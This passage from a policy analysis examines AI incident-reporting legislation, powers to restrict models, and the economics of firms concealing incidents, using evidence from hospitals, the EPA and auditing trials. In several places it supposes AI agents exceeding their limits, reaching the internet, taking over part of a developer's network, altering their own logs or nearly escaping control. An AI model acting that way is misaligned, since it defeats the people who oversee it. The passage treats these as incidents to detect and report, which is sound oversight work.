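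The FRONTIER Act protects verification organisations but leaves developers open to lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed organisation had assessed, nobody could sue the organisation unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers. But the main penalty for a careless assessment would then be losing the licence, so the Under Secretary would have to be willing to revoke licences.

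### Who can hold back a model

No federal agency has to approve a model before its release, but the export controls of June 12 still forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. According to Bullock, the controls forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model. Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

A vulnerability had prompted the decision, and people disputed how serious it was. Bullock argues that even if the government was right to act, it improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use in November, so the restriction did not keep the Fable line off the market permanently.

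The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a clearer power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and treats it as imminent if it is present or impending. The Secretary could therefore block a release in advance, or stop a developer from running a model that it never meant to release.

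The process has two steps:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
2. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Congress would receive each order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only the final ones.

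The Secretary could restrict a model for particular users or purposes, much as California banned Waymo from freeways without closing its service. But the Secretary could act only if there were the prospect of a catastrophe, while California did not have to wait for a crash. The Secretary would also lack a ground that California used against Cruise, the misrepresentation of safety information. A developer that concealed an incident could face fines and a court order to comply, but the concealment alone would not justify suspending its model.

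The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another decision like the one on Fable, because an administration could cite another national security ground. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

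### The White House task force

While the bills were pending, the White House began to demand incident reports without a new law. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the president's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

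The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building the reporting system. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA listed notifying the government as a voluntary practice. A developer could reasonably wonder whether it had a legal duty to report, and after June it might decide to comply without waiting for an answer.

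The task force may also be moving towards offering leniency in exchange for incident reports. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies agreed, developers would get something like the leniency the FAA offers pilots, but agencies could not protect them from private lawsuits.

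In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety monitoring teams by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

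Who receives the reports also matters, because a developer might be less candid if it thought officials could use its reports as leverage in an unrelated dispute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The FRONTIER Act would not settle those concerns, because the Commerce Secretary would both appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports and decide whether to restrict a model.

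### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action in September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor.

Like the SANDBOX Act, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, so they will decide which bills advance in the new Congress. That could help Trahan, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper, so a new version may have to give developers less relief or require more of them.

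The Senate may want different terms. An outline from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also pairs federal incident reporting with preemption of state rules on catastrophic risk, but it would send the reports to the Department of Homeland Security and let developers' employees file them anonymously. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. All three state laws will be in force from January, probably well before Congress can replace them.

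## How selective reporting arises and what limits it

All of these laws and bills rely on developers to report events that could hurt their own business. In the cases so far, such events have gone missing in six ways:

| How an event goes missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Not looking | Ford learned of a fatal crash from a social media post |
| Narrow classification | FAA reviewers classified none of 874 flagged events around Reagan National as a near midair collision |
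| Delay | Tesla reported many crashes several months late |
| Redaction | Car makers can keep parts of their account of a crash from the public |
| Omission | Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Falsehood | Cruise claimed that it had "proactively" shared its full video, although one regulator had to ask for it |

A firm can often avoid looking for events, or classify them narrowly, without breaking a rule. Vague rules make this easier. Wei and Heim describe how, when NHTSA's requirements for handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, car makers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem it had said was not a safety issue.

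A precise rule can also lead to selective reporting if it contains a loophole. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Regulators sometimes create the gap themselves, as the FDA did when it let device makers file summaries that the public could not see.

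### What hospitals miss

Measuring how many incidents go unrecorded requires a separate list of what happened. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had such a list for hospitals because it had investigated the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examines whether the hospitals had recorded those events.

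According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 patient harm events. They had failed to record 49% of them in any incident reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. They had definitely recorded the other 94. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and that they reported only five.

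Together, these figures suggest that 12% to 17% of the events hospitals should have reported reached an outside body. The estimate assumes that hospitals recorded those events as often as other harm events, and it is based on just 15 cases.

Much of this under-reporting probably wasn't meant to deceive anyone. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. An AI developer could miss incidents in the same way if its staff saw agents exceed their limits and considered it an ordinary bug.

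Hospitals have become better at recording events since 2012, when, according to TechTarget, the inspector general found that they were missing 86% of them. But better recording does not guarantee better reporting, because a firm that knows about an event still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a firm knows about an incident and its regulator does not. If the firm reports it, it pays a cost, *C*, to prepare the report, and there is a chance, *q*, that the report will lead the regulator to withdraw a permission worth *V*. If the firm conceals the incident, there is a chance, *p*, that somebody will find out. The firm then pays a fine, *F*, and has a chance, *r*, of losing the permission. A firm that cares only about money will report when:

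C + qV < p(F + rV)

Take some invented figures. The report costs $1 million, the permission is worth $1 billion, the fine is $50 million, and a firm caught concealing an incident has a 50% chance of losing its permission. The other two probabilities then decide what the firm does:

| Chance that a report costs the permission (*q*) | Chance that somebody discovers concealment (*p*) | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Result |
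|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | $21 million | $27.5 million | Reports |
| 5% | 5% | $51 million | $27.5 million | Conceals |
| 5% | 10% | $51 million | $55 million | Reports |

A small increase in the risk of reporting, from 2% to 5%, is enough to make the firm conceal the incident. To get it to report again, the regulator could change any one of four things:

| What the regulator changes | Starting value | Value needed |
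|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report costs the permission (*q*) | 5% | Below 2.65% |
| Chance that somebody discovers concealment (*p*) | 5% | Above 9.3% |
| Chance of losing the permission after discovery (*r*) | 50% | Above 97% |
| Fine (*F*) | $50 million | Above $520 million |

The fine would have to increase more than tenfold, whereas less than doubling the chance of discovery would be enough. A more valuable permission would not help much either, because the firm would stand to lose more whether it reported or concealed. When the permission is worth far more than the fine, the firm's choice depends mainly on whether *q* is smaller than *p* × *r*, the chance that the firm will lose the permission if it conceals.

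A regulator that ties permission to a low number of reported incidents therefore gives firms a reason to conceal them. Suppose it withdraws permission from any firm that files five reports in a year. The fifth report would cost the firm $1,001 million. Concealing the incident would cost $550 million on average even if discovery were certain, so the firm would never file a fifth report. Even if firms always lost their permission when a concealed incident was discovered, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 95% to make reporting the less costly choice. If two firms each had five incidents, one that reported all five would lose its permission, while one that concealed some would probably keep it. Counting a clean record towards permission to expand creates a milder version of the same problem.

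The model also suggests that firms have most to gain from concealing serious incidents that nobody outside the firm can see, such as an agent taking over part of a developer's internal network. A firm has more reason to conceal a serious incident because it is more likely to lose its permission over one. It has less reason if the incident has a victim or a witness, because discovery is then more likely.

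For a plain reporting duty, *q* and *r* are roughly zero. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so if an unreported incident has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $50,000. A developer that feared a lawsuit or bad headlines could easily expect to lose more than that by reporting.

The model omits reputation, which can discourage or encourage disclosure. Customers may leave a company that admits to an incident, but they may be angrier with one that covered it up. The model also treats the firm as a single person with no conscience. In practice, an engineer may refuse to sign a misleading report, and a manager may hide an incident that the company's directors would have disclosed.

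Most importantly, the model covers only incidents the firm already knows about. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes a firm that would rather not find out whether its pollution equipment is faulty, because finding a fault makes the regulator more likely to hear of it. Heavier penalties for concealment can make the firm even less willing to look, since it can only conceal faults it has found.

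### Protection for prompt reports

A regulator can lower the risk of reporting by promising leniency. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this with its Audit Policy in 1995, after firms complained that they had been penalized for disclosing their own violations. Coors, for example, had investigated its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which had not known about the emissions, sought more than $1 million in fines after Coors disclosed them.

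Under the Audit Policy, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The firm must also take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that caused, or could cause, serious harm.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues compared the disclosed violations with those in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases:

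| | Disclosed by firms | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping failures | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average proposed fine | $5,674, before any reduction | $17,800 in cases the EPA decided itself |

In one group of 600 disclosed violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA's count of disclosures therefore made the scheme look more useful than it was.

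The exclusion of serious harm must explain part of the difference, but the terms of the deal may explain more. Pfaff and colleagues consider a firm that thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught. It will disclose a violation only if the regulator forgives more than 90% of the fine, however large the fine is. The EPA forgives the punitive part of the fine but still charges the firm for any money it saved by breaking the rule. A firm saves little by failing to file a form and a lot by not buying pollution equipment, so the offer is most generous for paperwork violations. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation because the EPA's data did not separate the two parts of each fine.

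Disclosure may still be a sign that a firm is policing itself. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy with similar facilities that had not, giving a sample of 19,986 facilities. Among those required to report toxic releases, the expected number of abnormal releases, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% after disclosure relative to facilities that had not disclosed.

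The improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that firms that disclosed had earned the lighter enforcement they received. However, facilities report their own toxic releases, so one that had become better at hiding leaks would also appear to have improved.

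Leniency may work best when there is also a real threat of enforcement. Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement and if they had immunity from prosecution, but other research on the policy found that enforcement had no such effect.

A regulator can also offer the most leniency to whoever reports first. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier tested this in a laboratory with groups of people who had caused harm together, and found that the members raced to report. A developer and a business that uses its agent might do the same if both knew about an incident. If the agent misbehaves on the developer's own servers, there is no other party that could report first.

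### An independent recipient

Firms and employees may report more freely to a body that cannot punish them, which is why the FAA chose NASA to receive pilots' reports. But having such a recipient is not enough to make a scheme succeed. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, and Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, some of which later left because they thought it was ineffective.

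AI developers would need a reason to take part. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes that developers should receive safety information from each other only if they contribute their own. This would reward participation, but a developer could contribute only minor incidents and still learn from the others' serious ones. The recipient of the reports would therefore need a way to check what each developer left out.

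Even a trusted recipient depends on someone else to act on its warnings, as the collision near Reagan National showed.

### Making concealment easier to discover

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of discovery cheaply. If ten employees know about an incident and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 9.6%, which is just enough to make the firm in the example report the incident itself. A firm can lower this chance by telling fewer people, and fear of retaliation may keep all the employees silent.

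Anonymity helps only partly. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of reprisal persists even when only the reporter knows who filed the report. Investigators also find it hard to follow up anonymous tips, and AI incidents often need technical follow-up. A good channel would let employees answer an investigator's questions while staying anonymous to their employer.

People harmed by a product can report incidents too, but few of them contact the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A regulator could therefore learn more by requiring businesses that provide AI services to pass on serious complaints. It could also give everyone a single place to report, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for chemical spills,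 railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. The centre sends each report to the right agency.

This works only if victims can connect the problem to AI, which the Philadelphia police apparently could not.

### Audits that firms do not control

Auditors can find incidents that have no victim if they have a reason to tell the truth. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to submit annual audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some auditors charged less than the measurements cost, which suggests that they did not always take them.

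Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. Half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent technicians, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
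- in the second year, they linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to file such a report. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors had found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn its true level.

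The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. It also concerned industrial plants, where a technician can return a few weeks later and take a similar reading, while an AI incident is harder to rerun. Still, AI companies that promise to hire outside auditors, as six did in early December, are proposing something close to Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, collect the fees from developers and have a second team repeat some of the checks.

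The second team would do better to sample alerts that the developer investigated and decided not to report than to sample agent runs at random. If one run in 10,000 involved a control incident, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including any. If 2% of the dismissed alerts were really reportable incidents, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling these alerts would also expose narrow classification, because the auditors would see the events that staff had dismissed. They would still need some random runs to look for incidents that never caused an alert.

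### Keeping the evidence

None of these checks works if the evidence has been destroyed, like the message board that OpenAI wiped. A preservation rule like the one GovAI recommends would also make concealment riskier over time, because an employee or auditor who became suspicious a year later could still look at the records.

Detailed records help anyone who sues or prosecutes the developer that kept them. Lawyers for US companies complained in the 1990s that a self-audit could become a "prosecutorial road map". A developer with that worry may keep fewer logs, and a ban on deleting records would not prevent this. The rule therefore also has to specify what the developer must log.

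### Raising the cost of concealment

A regulator can punish concealment only if the firm clearly had a duty to report. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers establish what they must report before they release a model. Each would write a document arguing that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

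If a developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet from a test, it would have to report any agent that did, even if nobody came to harm. This would leave the developer less room to classify incidents narrowly. But it would still write the claims and could protect itself by making them vague, so the government would have to review them. Ortega's proposal also covers only models in public use, though the same method could apply to internal ones.

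Requiring firms to sign a statement when they have no incidents to report, as NHTSA did until 2025, would add little work. A firm hiding an incident would then have to lie in writing, and a named person would have to take responsibility for the statement. Such statements would do little about firms that avoid looking for incidents, because an executive who knows of none can sign honestly. An AI developer's statement should therefore also include the share of activity the developer monitored.

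Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a bond when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. The regulator would already hold the money, so it would not have to spend months trying to collect a fine. In the example, where the firm had a 5% chance of losing its permission if it reported and a 5% chance of being caught if it concealed, the bond would have to exceed $470 million. The largest developers might be able to afford that, but it would shut out smaller ones. Someone would also have to judge good faith, and returning the bond to firms because they reported few incidents would reward them for not reporting.

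Whatever form the penalty takes, it should be heavier for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of withdrawing permission whether a firm reports an incident or is caught hiding it. Reporting then costs the firm $501 million, and the firm will conceal the incident unless the chance of discovery exceeds 91%.

A regulator can still act against a dangerous product whose maker reported honestly by restricting only the dangerous part, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. For a firm, a 50% chance of losing a tenth of a permission is the same expected loss as a 5% chance of losing all of it. The regulator can therefore impose restrictions often after honest reports if it keeps them narrow, and reserve full withdrawal for firms that conceal incidents or cannot make their products safe.

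If penalties are heavy, a firm that has already missed a reporting deadline may decide never to report. The penalty should therefore be lower when a firm reports an incident late than when somebody else exposes it. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, so a regulator that punishes concealment should also require a minimum amount of monitoring and testing.

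### Buying immunity

Critics of leniency object that it lets firms break the rules, report themselves and pay no penalty. US states have tested this. From the 1990s, many passed laws to encourage environmental self-audits, and some offered firms much more protection than the EPA did. "Privilege" laws kept audit documents out of legal proceedings, and immunity laws reduced or removed penalties for firms that reported their own violations.

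*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic pollution across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and government inspections. Sweeping immunity increased both, because firms had less reason to prevent violations. The results therefore support the critics only on sweeping immunity. The comparison allowed for national trends and for lasting differences between states and industries, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because states chose their own laws.

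Regulators can limit immunity by making firms give up what they gained from a violation. Pfaff and colleagues point out that if firms could keep the savings, they might plan temporary violations and confess just before an inspection. A developer that saved $5 million by leaving its internal agents unmonitored should therefore lose at least $5 million, even if it promptly reports the incident that followed. Victims could also remain free to sue a firm that is protected from the regulator's penalties.

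Deciding whether to protect reports of serious harm is harder. The EPA and the FAA both refuse to protect them, which makes sense when somebody would probably learn of the harm anyway. But an AI agent that nearly escapes its developer's control may leave no victim or outside witness. The developer may be the only possible source of a report, so leniency is more useful in such cases than after a public accident. Leniency should still exclude incidents the company knowingly allowed or failed to fix after an earlier report.

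### Too many reports

Another objection is that too many trivial reports will bury the serious ones. The GTE batteries show that this can happen, and Wei and Heim warn that thresholds can be too low as well as too vague. A firm might send thousands of minor reports to make a serious one harder to notice.

A regulator can avoid much of this by asking for less detail about minor events. Firms could group events with the same cause and report monthly totals, which would have turned GTE's 511 violations into one report about batteries. The regulator could then request full details of a random sample. If firms reported 10,000 minor events in a year and staff read 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that made up 1% of the total.

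Random reading would probably miss a single serious event that a firm had deliberately classified as minor. The regulator would need a short list of events that always require a full report, such as an agent altering its own logs, and auditors who check whether firms follow it. For urgent cases, Wei and Heim suggest a brief first notice that the firm can amend as it investigates. The regulator could then decide quickly which incidents need attention, and the firm could not use an unfinished investigation as a reason for delay.
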